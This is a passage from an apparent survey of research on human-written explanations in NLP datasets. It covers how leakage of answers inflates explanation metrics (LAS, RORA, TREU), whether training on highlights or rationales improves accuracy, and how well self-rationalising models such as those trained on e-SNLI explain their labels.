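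The leakage test also counts lucky guesses as leaks. With three options, a reader who learns nothing from an explanation will still pick the right answer about a third of the time. LAS gives leaking explanations less weight when they are in the majority, but it still counts everything the reader gains from them.

The problem remains when people rate the explanations. Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate human and machine explanations on a five-point scale. The ratings correlated more strongly with whether T5 could guess the answer from the explanation alone than with LAS. People who already see the right answer may favor explanations that repeat it.

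### Removing the clues

A simple correction is to remove the answer from the explanation before scoring it. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images, masks every mention of the predicted answer. Masking would stop "The answer is in the air" from getting a full score, but it would help little with e-SNLI, where the clue is usually a phrase such as "does not imply" rather than the word "neutral".

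Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to find such clues automatically. They first train a small, simple model to predict the label from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are probably leaks, because a model this simple is unlikely to follow an argument. A second model then rewrites those words to suit each possible label, which produces versions of the explanation with misleading clues. Finally, the researchers train a larger model on all the versions and penalise it for depending on anything that works in only some of them. The score is the average of:

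log p(label | input and explanation) − log p(label | input)

If the explanation raises the probability of the right label from 0.4 to 0.8, this is ln(0.8) − ln(0.4), or about 0.69.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested the method by comparing the human explanations in CoS-E and ECQA with deliberately bad ones. In the table, "accuracy gain" is ordinary simulatability. Scores can be compared only within a column.

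| Explanation | Accuracy gain | LAS | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.425 | 0.365 | 1.30 |
| ECQA with the answer added | 0.432 | 0.373 | 1.33 |
| CoS-E | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.398 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.402 | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| Bare statement of the answer | 0.432 | 0.506 | 0.025 |

A bare statement of the answer scores higher than a careful human explanation on ordinary simulatability, and the gap is larger under LAS. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LAS could not be computed for the bare answers because all of them leaked, leaving the non-leaking group empty. RORA scores bare answers near zero, and adding the answer to an ECQA explanation barely changes its RORA score. RORA also scores CoS-E explanations only slightly higher than a sentence that repeats the question with the answer filled in.

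RORA is the best of these corrections for explanation labels, but it only works if clues can be separated cleanly enough from reasons. In "Child does not imply daughter", the phrase "does not imply" is both a clue and a reason. The penalty for relying on clues also needs tuning. When the researchers made it very large, the scores of good and bad explanations all fell towards zero.

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should penalise an explanation that only repeats the predicted label. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) propose that a good measure should give such an explanation its highest score, because nothing could be more consistent with the label. This is a reasonable check on whether a measure detects consistency. However, they acknowledge that such an explanation reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and they recommend that future work look beyond consistency.

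Their experiments also show how much simulatability depends on what the reader already knows. Five people answered 50 commonsense questions with and without the label as an explanation, and were about 52 percentage points more accurate with it. In another version, the researchers replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp"), which made it hard for readers to use their common sense. The gain rose to about 72 points, although the explanations contained the same information.

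Another way to reduce leakage is to test the explanation on a different question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives a language model an explanation of another model's answer, then has it predict how that model will answer an altered version of the question. Repeating the original answer is less useful if the altered question calls for a different answer. Rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose brought only very small gains. This test suits explanations of a model's behaviour better than explanation labels, because annotators who justify a gold label aren't trying to predict what a model will do.

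### What do the explanations add?

For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), one researcher read all 1,221 explanations in the development set of CoS-E's larger version and sorted them by whether they gave away the answer (leakage) and whether they supplied background knowledge that would help someone reach it. Three colleagues independently sorted 100 of them, with a kappa of 0.84 for leakage and 0.65 for background knowledge.

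The last column of the table shows how often a T5 model chose the right answer when it received explanations of each kind. Its training data included explanations for 5% of the questions.

| Kind of explanation | Number | Example | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, no leak | 59 (4.8%) | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." | 59.9% |
| Adds knowledge, leaks | 82 (6.7%) | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." | 87.4% |
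| No knowledge, no leak | 533 (43.7%) | "This word is most relevant" | 54.7% |
| No knowledge, leaks | 547 (44.8%) | "discount shop retail shop" | 89.0% |

The last two rows together make up 88.45% of the explanations. The model did about as well whether or not the leaks contained knowledge. Someone who looked only at the model's accuracy would therefore rate "discount shop retail shop" as an excellent explanation of where to find a cheap book.

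Sun and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare CoS-E and ECQA explanations for the same 120 questions. The workers found that 85.8% of the ECQA explanations added background knowledge, compared with 30.0% for CoS-E. (The paper's abstract and introduction give other percentages, which conflict with each other.) The CoS-E figure is higher than the 11.55% the researchers found in their own sorting, perhaps because the workers applied a looser standard. The workers agreed only moderately about which explanations added knowledge, with a kappa of 0.43.

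In another test, the researchers wrote empty explanations for 100 questions that only combined the question and its answer. They asked people which explanation they would give someone who lacked the necessary background. People preferred the ECQA explanation to the empty one in 73% of cases. For CoS-E, they rejected both in 92% of cases, and chose the empty explanation slightly more often than the CoS-E one.

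ECQA explanations are more informative than CoS-E explanations, but they also give away the answer more often. People who saw the explanation and the options but not the question could pick the right answer for 78% of ECQA explanations and 43% of CoS-E explanations. Thoroughness is part of the reason, because an explanation that rules out four of five options identifies the answer.

ECQA's explanations always discuss the right option first, so a model can also get the answer from sentence order, without using the reasons given. A model trained on the explanations in their original order answered 97.8% of questions correctly, but only 76.3% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the test explanations. Shuffling didn't change the facts, so the model must have been using their order.

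### How large are the gains?

Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that including just 5% of the explanations in training can improve performance by 47.22% for CoS-E and 57.14% for ECQA. Both figures are relative increases. CoS-E accuracy rose from 40.68% to 59.89%, or 19 percentage points. This result covers only the 59 explanations that added knowledge without leaking, so it amounts to about 11 more correct answers. ECQA accuracy rose from 54.95% to 86.35%, or 31 points.

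The starting points are also too low for a comparison with having no explanation, because they come from a model that was trained without explanations but given them in the test, which lowered its accuracy. The same model answered 57.00% of all the questions correctly when it was given no explanations. The gain for ECQA over that figure is about 29 points. This gain still combines the effects of knowledge and leakage, because Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences but did not remove the explanations that leaked the answer.

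Their clearest result comes from QuaRTz, a set of questions about relationships such as density and weight. Each question comes with a general statement that helps with the answer without giving it away. T5 answered 70.88% of the questions correctly without the statements and 81.51% when trained and tested with all of them. This gain of nearly 11 points shows that an explanation can help a model without revealing the answer. When only 5% of the training questions had statements, however, accuracy was 67.86%, about 3 points lower than with no statements.

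### A score based on helpfulness

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, take a more favourable view of CoS-E. They argue that an explanation should be judged by how much it helps a model predict the label, even if people consider it poor. When they supplied explanations in both training and testing, T5's accuracy rose from 0.695 to 0.878 on the smaller version of CoS-E and from 0.572 to 0.989 on ECQA.

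They also noticed that a model may need practice before it can use explanations. Their measure, TREU, therefore adds two gains:

TREU = (A − C) + (B − C)

Here A is the accuracy of a model given explanations in both training and testing, B is the accuracy of a model given them only in testing, and C is the accuracy of a model never given them. Yao and colleagues define simulatability as B − C. For ECQA, A was 0.989, B was 0.746 and C was 0.572, so TREU is (0.989 − 0.572) + (0.746 − 0.572) = 0.591.

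TREU rewards leakage because its formula doesn't distinguish a reason from a clue to the answer. If every explanation stated the answer and both models used it, A and B would both be 1. With C at 0.60, TREU would then reach its highest possible score, 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, because the leak would count twice. The accuracy of 98.9% on ECQA is close to the 97.8% that Sun and colleagues got from explanations in their original order, and they showed that much of that result depended on the order.

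The findings that CoS-E explanations help a model and that most of them explain nothing can therefore both be true. Yao and colleagues themselves caution that people may not judge higher-scoring explanations to be better.

TREU can also penalise good explanations. It gave e-SNLI's explanations a score of −0.157, even though they raised accuracy from 0.907 to 0.981 for a model trained with them. The score was negative because they lowered the accuracy of a model trained without them to 0.676. The drop was largest for neutral pairs. Yao and colleagues suspect that this model had trouble with negation, and advise annotators to avoid counterexamples. But "Child does not imply daughter" is a good explanation because it denies an inference. Rewriting it to suit a model that has not trained with explanations would make it worse for a human reader, and the model trained with them did not have this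 trouble.

### Where the tests disagree

The table shows Yao and colleagues' results for T5. In ComVE, the task is to choose which of two sentences goes against common sense. The last column, which is not part of TREU, divides the trained model's gain by the largest possible gain, (A − C) / (1 − C), because a model that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve.

| Dataset | No explanations (C) | Only in testing (B) | Training and testing (A) | TREU | Share of possible gain |
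|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.591 | 97% |
| CoS-E, larger version | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 50% |
| CoS-E, smaller version | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | 0.133 | 60% |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | −0.157 | 80% |
| ComVE | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | −0.284 | 58% |

Yao and colleagues emphasise that TREU ranked the five datasets in the same order for T5 and for another model, BART, whereas simulatability swapped the last two. Those two datasets had similar simulatability scores on BART, −0.230 and −0.216. A ranking can also be wrong even when it is the same for both models, since both can exploit the same leaks.

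TREU ranks e-SNLI fourth, but the share of possible gain ranks it second on both BART and T5. TREU also ranks the larger version of CoS-E above the smaller one, probably because the larger version's questions have five options instead of three, which leaves the model more room to improve. The share of possible gain ranks the smaller version higher on both models. Hase and colleagues also considered the smaller version better, because the larger one contains duplicates. Neither measure can distinguish explanations that give reasons from those that leak the answer.

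The tests give much more consistent results for ECQA and CoS-E. ECQA scores higher on simulatability, TREU and RORA, and human readers also judged it better. This ranking does not depend on ECQA's tendency to give away the answer, because RORA reduces the effect of leakage and the readers looked specifically for background knowledge. The size of the gap varies, with CoS-E scoring more than half as much as ECQA on accuracy gain but less than a third as much on RORA.

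Background knowledge is a sensible standard for commonsense questions but would be a poor one for NLI, where a good explanation may only need to relate two phrases that the reader can already see. None of the automatic tests checks whether an explanation is true. A false statement that pointed to the right answer could raise a model's accuracy, and Jiang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that RORA does not assess factual accuracy. Researchers would still need to read a sample of a dataset's explanations before using it, preferably with the gold labels hidden at first so that they can see which explanations give the answer away.

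## Does training on human explanations make predictions more accurate?

Adding explanations to the test questions can raise accuracy simply because the explanations give away the answers. Researchers avoid this problem when they use explanations only in training and test the model on new texts without them. If the model is more accurate than one trained on labels alone, the explanations have probably helped it learn the task.

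### Deleting the evidence

Zaidan and colleagues ran this test on their film reviews with a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each word in its vocabulary. Apart from some scaling, a review's score is the sum of its words' weights, and the classifier labels the review positive if the score is positive. The training algorithm looks for weights that give every positive review a score of at least 1 and every negative review a score of −1 or lower.

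To make use of the highlights, the researchers created several copies of each review and deleted a different highlighted passage from each copy. A positive review should look less positive without some of its evidence, so they added a requirement:

score(full review) − score(copy) ≥ µ

Here µ is the smallest acceptable drop. For a negative review, the score should rise by at least µ instead. Suppose µ is 0.5, and deleting "the romance was enchanting" lowers a review's score from 1.4 to 1.1. The drop of 0.3 is too small, so training pushes toward higher weights for those words. Because the score is a sum, the words outside the passage cancel out in the subtraction, and the requirement affects only the highlighted words.

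Some highlights are weak evidence, so the algorithm doesn't have to meet every requirement. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (shortfalls on the reviews) + C_contrast × (shortfalls on the copies)

where w is the list of weights. The first term keeps the weights small, and C and C_contrast set the cost of each kind of shortfall.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the training reviews still gave 91.7%.

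Highlighting roughly doubled most annotators' time, so 800 fully highlighted reviews are more fairly compared with 1,600 reviews that had only labels. Accuracy was 89.3% with the highlighted reviews and 88.5% with the larger set. Highlighting only 400 of the 800 reviews gave 89.2% and would take about three-quarters of the time. By this rough estimate, highlighting was a slightly better use of most annotators' time than labelling more reviews.

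An ordinary classifier did best when trained on full reviews, worse when trained on reviews with the highlighted passages removed, and worst when trained only on the highlighted passages.

The conditions also favoured explanations. All the highlights came from one careful person. The classifier had no earlier training on English text, so "enchanting" and "tedious" started out as just two of the 17,744 items in its vocabulary, with no information about their meaning. Most later researchers have used models already trained on a great deal of text.

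Zaidan and Eisner's follow-up, *Modeling Annotators* (2008), replaced the edited copies with a statistical model of the annotator. The model estimates which passages someone who knew the right weights would probably highlight, so the algorithm can infer the weights from the highlights. The 2007 paper had proposed this to allow for impatient or careless annotators.

### Penalties, extractors and rules

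Neural networks do not have a single weight for each word, so researchers have to estimate how much each word contributes to an answer. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) sets out the usual objective:

total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

The label loss penalises wrong labels. The explanation loss measures how far the model's importance scores are from the human highlight, and λ sets how much weight this loss gets. The importance scores can come from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, or from attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word as it processes the others.

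Suppose the annotator of the swing pair marks "mother" and "daughter" but not "playing", so the human scores are 1, 1 and 0. If the model's scores are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, the differences are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which add up to an explanation loss of 2.4. Training reduces this loss by shifting importance from "playing" to the other two words, even though "playing" is also a valid reason for the neutral label.

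An explain-then-predict model separates the two steps. One network, the extractor, selects words from the input, and another, the predictor, chooses a label from those words alone. The extractor can learn from human highlights through a loss that checks every word:

loss = label loss + (λ / L) × (sum of the highlight losses for all L words)

A word adds to the sum if the extractor or the annotator selected it, but not both. At test time the extractor produces the highlight, so no person has to.

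Researchers can also train one network both to label texts and to mark the important words, hoping that learning one task will help with the other. Hartmann and Sonntag describe a comparison by Pruthi and colleagues in which this method needed more examples than an attention penalty and did slightly worse. For free-text explanations, the most common method is to turn them into rules, such as one that looks for "and his wife" between two names, and use the rules to label more training data.

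Hartmann and Sonntag's survey covers 29 studies and reports a decrease in performance for only one. This picture is probably too favourable, because researchers may not publish methods that fail. The survey also found almost no studies that compared different methods, so it is hard to tell which work best.

### When a model may already know the reason

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, were more doubtful. They noted that several teams had trained models to write explanations as well as labels without making the labels more accurate. They suggested that language models learn so much from their initial training that human explanations may add nothing for some tasks.

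To find out when explanations do help, they invented a task that no model could have learned in advance. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another. The first two entries are a code for which numbers to count. For example, one list begins with 962 and 1. According to its explanation, 962 stands for two pairs of numbers, (80, 40) and (17, 27), and 1 means that the first pair should be compared. The label is 1 because the list contains more 80s than 40s.

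The training data contained 500 different codes like 962, with only ten lists for each. Without explanations, RoBERTa chose the right label about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With explanations, its accuracy was above 98%. Without explanations, it reached only 87% even when trained on ten times as many lists.

The explanations were used in prediction as well as in training. For each new list, another network searched the explanations of the training lists and added the most relevant ones to the input. The input never included an explanation of the new list itself, so nobody could have leaked the list's label through one.

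The same method made no significant difference on real data. Hase and Bansal tried it on e-SNLI and on two datasets, SemEval and TACRED, in which a model must identify how two people or things are related. Across nine comparisons with different amounts of training data, the effect on accuracy ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 percentage points. By comparison, doubling the number of labelled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

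SemEval and TACRED were weak tests because they had only 203 and 169 explanations. The e-SNLI result is more informative because each of its about 549,000 training pairs had an explanation. Accuracy was 91.41% with all the explanations and 91.06% without them.

Hase and Bansal conclude that an explanation can help only if it lets the model work something out better than it could from the input alone. The explanation must also be relevant to other examples, and the model must be able to find and interpret it. In the number task, removing the code from the lists cut accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%, because the search had nothing left to match. They add that both networks need to work reasonably well before researchers can train them together.

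Real explanations may not meet these conditions. For example, RoBERTa may well have already learned the fact in the e-SNLI explanation "Not all babies are blonde", and that fact would help with few other sentence pairs. Hase and Bansal could not determine which condition e-SNLI failed to meet.

Many researchers hope that explanations will also stop models from relying on coincidences. To test this, Hase and Bansal gave the model an explanation containing only the two numbers that determined the label, leaving out the misleading pair. Accuracy was still only about 75%, even when the misleading pair agreed with the right one no more often than chance. A person would understand the two extra numbers as an instruction, but nothing in the input distinguished them from the other numbers in the list.

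These results concern explanations that a model looks up, and the e-SNLI test used free text. They do not rule out gains from highlights or from the penalties described above.

### Missing words cost more than extra ones

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied highlights in the datasets MultiRC (reading comprehension), FEVER (fact-checking) and e-SNLI. One MultiRC passage describes a girl named Susan inviting all her friends to a party, and the model has to judge whether "5" is the right answer to how many people she called. The passage says she has five friends, but then discusses which of them can come. Their model judged this incorrectly when given the words its extractor had selected, but correctly when given only the human highlight.

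On MultiRC, BERT, an earlier relative of RoBERTa, was right 68% of the time when given the full text and 74% when given only the words people had highlighted. A model has to find the right words itself in a new text, so training on highlights may not add six points. Carton and colleagues therefore introduced errors into the human highlights to see how accurately a model would have to choose words to improve its predictions.

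The advantage over the full text disappeared once they dropped about 40% of the highlighted words. Adding irrelevant words did much less harm, even when they added as many as the highlight already contained. The story about Susan suggests why. Without "five" the question has no answer, but a few extra words about the party are easy to ignore. But the token-by-token loss penalizes both errors equally. On FEVER and e-SNLI, an extractor would have to find more than 90% of the highlighted words to do better than the full text.

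Some highlights were also much more useful than others. When BERT saw only the highlight, it got 26% of the MultiRC examples wrong. With the full text, it would have got only about a quarter of those right, so switching to highlights lost a correct answer in roughly 7% of all examples. Since accuracy still rose by six points overall, the highlights must have corrected a wrong answer in about 13% of all examples.

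Carton and colleagues then made four changes to the standard extractor and predictor. They increased the penalty for missing a highlighted word to as much as five times the normal level. They had the extractor select whole sentences instead of single words. They tagged words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones from the predictor. They also tried selective supervision, which ignores any highlight that does not lead the predictor to the right label.

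They trained 72 versions each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, with different combinations of settings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, human highlight only | Standard extractor and predictor | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

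The standard method was less accurate than ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets, even though it was trained on human highlights. The best modified versions improved on BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, though the last gain was not statistically significant. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because choosing the best of 72 versions favours those that scored well by chance.

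The improvement on MultiRC fits the results of the experiment with damaged highlights. The standard extractor found only 53% of the words that people had highlighted, below the roughly 60% that the predictor needed. The best version found 78%, although more than half of the words it selected were still ones that people had not highlighted.

Selective supervision made no significant difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on FEVER and e-SNLI, and none of the best versions used it. It also made the extractor worse at finding the highlights that did lead to the right answer, lowering its F1 score for them from 79.0 to 61.2 on FEVER. Carton and colleagues suggest that the extractor may have had too little training data. The test for harmful highlights was also crude. By the MultiRC figures, it would discard about 26% of all highlights to remove the 7% that turned a correct answer into a wrong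 one.

Treating the words in a highlight unequally therefore helps, but nobody has shown here that discarding whole explanations does. A highlight that is insufficient for a particular model can still teach an extractor which words people consider relevant.

Tagging words improves accuracy but also weakens the guarantee that the explanation is faithful. A predictor given only the highlight has to base its answer on those words, but one given the whole text with tags can also use words outside the highlight.

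### Mixed results from a wider test

Kamp and colleagues ran the most systematic recent test of human highlights, using an attention penalty to train BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. These models are small, with 110 to 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used 14 versions of tasks from six datasets and trained each model three times. In eight of the versions, the highlights were adapted from grammatical or name labels. For example, the task might be to decide whether a sentence mentions a person, with the person's name as the highlight.

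The penalty improved average performance in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as chance alone would produce. Some of the gains were more than noise, however. Five of BERT's six improvements were consistent across the three runs, while none of GPT-Neo's were.

BERT gained most when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, models decide whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. The penalty raised BERT's F1 score by about 1% on topics in the training data and 14% on new topics. Highlights may have helped it to recognise what arguments have in common instead of learning the vocabulary of each topic. But the other three models did not benefit on new topics, and Kamp and colleagues report that *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* found no reliable gain on unfamiliar kinds of text.

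Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the highlights in HateXplain. Marking every word that any annotator chose usually worked better than marking only the words that all of them chose. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words do more harm than extra ones.

### Larger models and explanations written by machines

Recent studies of larger models mostly use explanations written by other models. A language model also supplied the rationales in *MUSE* (2026), a collection of problems and solutions from scientific papers. These studies can show whether training on explanations helps, but they do not directly test human explanations.

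In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used explanations from GPT-3.5 to train LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets. They kept only explanations that led to the right answer, and collected 20,000 examples for each dataset. They trained one version of the model to give only the answer and another to write an explanation before answering.

Training on explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems. It also helped with two sets of school science questions. But accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, it fell by about 9 points, and still by nearly 5 after the researchers searched for better training settings.

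The effect depended on how hard the task was. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the gain from the accuracy of the model trained only on labels. The printed formula has a plus sign where the results require a minus. With that corrected, it is:

gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy without explanations

By this estimate, explanations stop helping once the label-only model is right about 84% of the time.

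To check whether the extra text was causing the harm, the researchers replaced the explanations in three datasets with meaningless filler of similar length. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training, so the content of the explanations must have been responsible. The researchers also examined 100 questions that only the label-only model had answered correctly. The model trained on explanations wrote an explanation that did not make sense in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and merely repeated the question in 23.

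Zhu and colleagues also measured reliability, by which they mean whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common one, and counted the share of samples that agreed with it as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

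A model that is 90% confident in all its answers but right on only 60% of them has a calibration error of 0.30. Training with explanations gave a lower error than training on labels alone for 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five datasets with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.51 with labels alone and 0.06 with explanations. Before either kind of training, it was between 0.11 and 0.12.

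Calibration improved most on the datasets where accuracy rose most, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but it may partly result from how calibration error is calculated. If a model is almost certain of every answer, its calibration error is roughly the share of answers it gets wrong, so any rise in accuracy reduces the error by about the same amount.

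The study doesn't separate the effect of learning from explanations from the effect of writing one before answering. On a maths problem, for example, writing out the steps may help however the model learned to do it. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tested the two separately. They used Chinese datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and topic classification, with explanations written by Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo model. They trained models from the Qwen1.5 family in several ways:

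| Training method | How the model answers | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Label straight away | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Explanation before label | Explanation first | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Explanation after label | Label straight away | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Labels and explanations as separate examples | Label straight away | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
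| Separate examples with separate losses | Label straight away | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

The scores are averages over five tasks. Only the method with separate losses did better than training on labels alone at every size. The other methods average the loss over all the words in a batch, and explanations contain many more words than labels. If a label has 2 words and its explanation has 98, the label makes up 2% of the training signal. Averaging the two losses separately and then adding them gives labels and explanations equal weight.

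The gain was 3.6 points for the smallest model, but only 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the largest. The smallest model gained most on Chinese linguistics (from 57.8 to 64.7) and on reading comprehension that required common sense (from 56.6 to 62.8). It gained only half a point on topic classification, where it already scored 91.6.

Even the models trained with separate losses did worse when they wrote an explanation before answering. The smallest model's score fell from 77.0 to 65.5, and the largest model's from 91.8 to 88.1. Training on explanations can therefore help a model even if it answers more accurately without writing one. Shi and colleagues examined the 7-billion-parameter model's errors and found that most came from misreading part of the text rather than from faulty logic. A written explanation tends to discuss the whole text, which gives a model more opportunities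 to misread something.

The gains were larger on tasks that the models had not trained on. Averaged over four such tasks, training on explanations raised the smallest model's score from 35.8 to 43.9 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 73.2 to 74.3. Shi and colleagues trained each model only once for this test, so the larger model's gain of about one point could be due to chance, but the smallest model's gain of eight points is much less likely to be.

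## What do models trained on human explanations learn to write?

Researchers also use human explanations to train self-rationalising models, which output an explanation along with each label. People read these explanations, so their quality matters even when the training doesn't make the labels more accurate. Wiegreffe and Marasović call low-quality data a bottleneck to building good models, but the evidence is mixed on whether it stops a model from explaining better than the people it learned from. Models pick up habits that most annotators share, but they can avoid many of the mistakes that individual annotators make.

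### What the training rewards

A text generator writes one word at a time, after giving every possible next word a probability. Training raises the probability of the words the annotator wrote by minimising

explanation loss = −(sum of log p(word | input and earlier words))

The explanation "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother" has 11 words. Seven of them ("does not imply", twice, and "and") would fit many other neutral pairs. If a model gives every word a probability of 0.1, its loss is about 25.3. If it learns to give the seven common words a probability of 0.9 but keeps "child", "daughter", "woman" and "mother" at 0.1, the loss falls to about 9.9. Learning the template removes most of the loss, although the model still can't identify which words in the two sentences matter.

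The loss doesn't measure whether an explanation is true or complete. If an annotator gives only one of the three arguments that an entailment pair requires, training teaches the model to stop after one. If 70% of annotators do this, a model that fits the data perfectly will give stopping a probability of 0.7. With greedy decoding, which researchers often use, the model always takes the most probable next word, so it will stop after one argument every time. Greedy decoding can also remove both valid reasons and mistakes that appear in only a minority of the annotators' explanations.

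### The first e-SNLI models

Camburu and colleagues trained the first models on e-SNLI in 2018. One of them turned each sentence pair into a list of numbers. A classifier used the list to choose a label, and another network used it to write an explanation for that label. The researchers trained both together:

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

The explanation loss is usually much larger because it adds up over many words, so α keeps it from dominating. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the most accurate labels on the validation set.

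This model labelled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, almost the same as the 84.01% for a version that gave no explanations. But most of its explanations were wrong. The researchers graded those for the 80 pairs it had labelled correctly among the first 100 in the test set, and the score was 34.68%.

They also trained two explain-then-predict models, in which a separate classifier predicted the label from the generated explanation alone. One of the two used attention, which let it draw on individual words in the two sentences as it generated the explanation.

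| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and explanation together | 83.96% | 34.68% | 10.58 |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% | 8.95 |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 6.1 |

Perplexity, calculated from the average loss per word, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Explanations improved as perplexity fell, but generating the explanation before the label may not be the reason. The researchers trained and selected the explain-first models purely for their explanations, whereas they selected the joint model for its labels. Adding attention then improved the explanations by another 14 points without changing the order.

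The lower label accuracy came mostly from the generated explanations. When given human explanations instead, the classifier predicted the right label 96.83% of the time.

Training penalises a single wrong word only slightly, and some of the faulty explanations reflect this. One premise describes three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis says they are putting out a fire inside it. The explain-first model without attention wrote that firemen "putting out of a subway station" need not be putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues note that this explanation is one word away from being correct, but they scored it zero.

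Camburu and colleagues also trained a model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. It explained only about 7 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, while a classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 66 correctly. They conclude that a model can use chance associations between words and labels to predict labels much more easily than to produce correct explanations. Even the joint model, which was given both sentences, explained only about 28 of these pairs correctly, though it labelled 80 correctly. Still, removing the premise reduced the number of correct labels by less than a fifth and the number of correct explanations by about three-quarters, which supports their conclusion.

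Learning to explain may also have slightly improved how the network represented sentences. When the researchers reused its sentence representations for ten other tasks, it did significantly better than the label-only network on four and worse on one. A network that learned to reproduce the input sentences instead did significantly worse on six and better on two, so learning to generate text was not enough to produce the benefit.

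The ability to explain did not carry over to other kinds of text. On MultiNLI, which covers a wider range of writing and speech, the joint model's explanations were mostly nonsense or off-topic. Among the pairs it labelled correctly, only 1.92% of the explanations were correct.

### When the model's explanations beat the human ones

Later models started with far more knowledge of English. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used T5, which had already been trained on a large collection of web pages. They put the word "explain" before an input and trained the model to output a label and an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI test pairs correctly.

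Five crowdworkers rated each of 100 examples from every dataset, judging whether the explanation supported its label. The table shows how often a majority accepted the explanation.

| Dataset | Human explanations | Model explanations |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 78% | 90% |
| CoS-E | 16% | 30% |
| Film reviews (highlights) | 99% | 94% |
| MultiRC (highlights) | 51% | 50% |

The model did better than people on both free-text datasets, although with 100 examples, each gap could easily be ten points larger or smaller. The 90% is not comparable with the 64% from 2018, because Camburu and colleagues required an entailment explanation to give every argument, while these raters only had to decide whether the explanation supported the label.

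A model that imitates people can write better explanations than they do if their mistakes vary. One worker may mistype a word and another may misread a premise, but neither mistake is the most probable output of a model trained on thousands of workers. T5's pretraining probably helped too. When Narang and colleagues kept all the e-SNLI labels but only 100 of the explanations, the model still had a higher BLEU score than the best 2018 model. On CoS-E, training on 100 explanations produced text about as good as training on the full dataset. The model may therefore have learned mainly the form of an explanation from these examples and relied on its pretraining for the content.

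By contrast, when a model was trained to highlight text using only 100 annotated film reviews, the overlap between its highlights and human ones was close to zero. Training on MultiRC required about 10,000 annotated examples.

The model was also much better than the 2018 model at explaining examples from a dataset whose explanations it had not trained on. It trained on explanations from e-SNLI but only labels from MultiNLI, and raters accepted 82% of the explanations it wrote for MultiNLI. The 2018 model had not trained on any MultiNLI labels, so part of the improvement may come from the newer model's greater familiarity with the texts.

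The CoS-E result also supports the idea of a ceiling. The model answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, but raters accepted only 30% of its explanations. The explanations evidently left out much of the information the model had about the questions, and it had been trained on data in which "health complications" counted as an acceptable explanation.

Imitating patterns in a dataset can also raise a model's score without improving its explanations. The largest model had a BLEU score of 33.7 on e-SNLI, compared with 22.5 for people. On CoS-E it scored 5.17, while explanations the researchers wrote themselves scored 0.51. Narang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned some of the "spurious characteristics" of the reference explanations, which a person writing a new explanation has no reason to reproduce.

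### Human highlights and more convincing explanations

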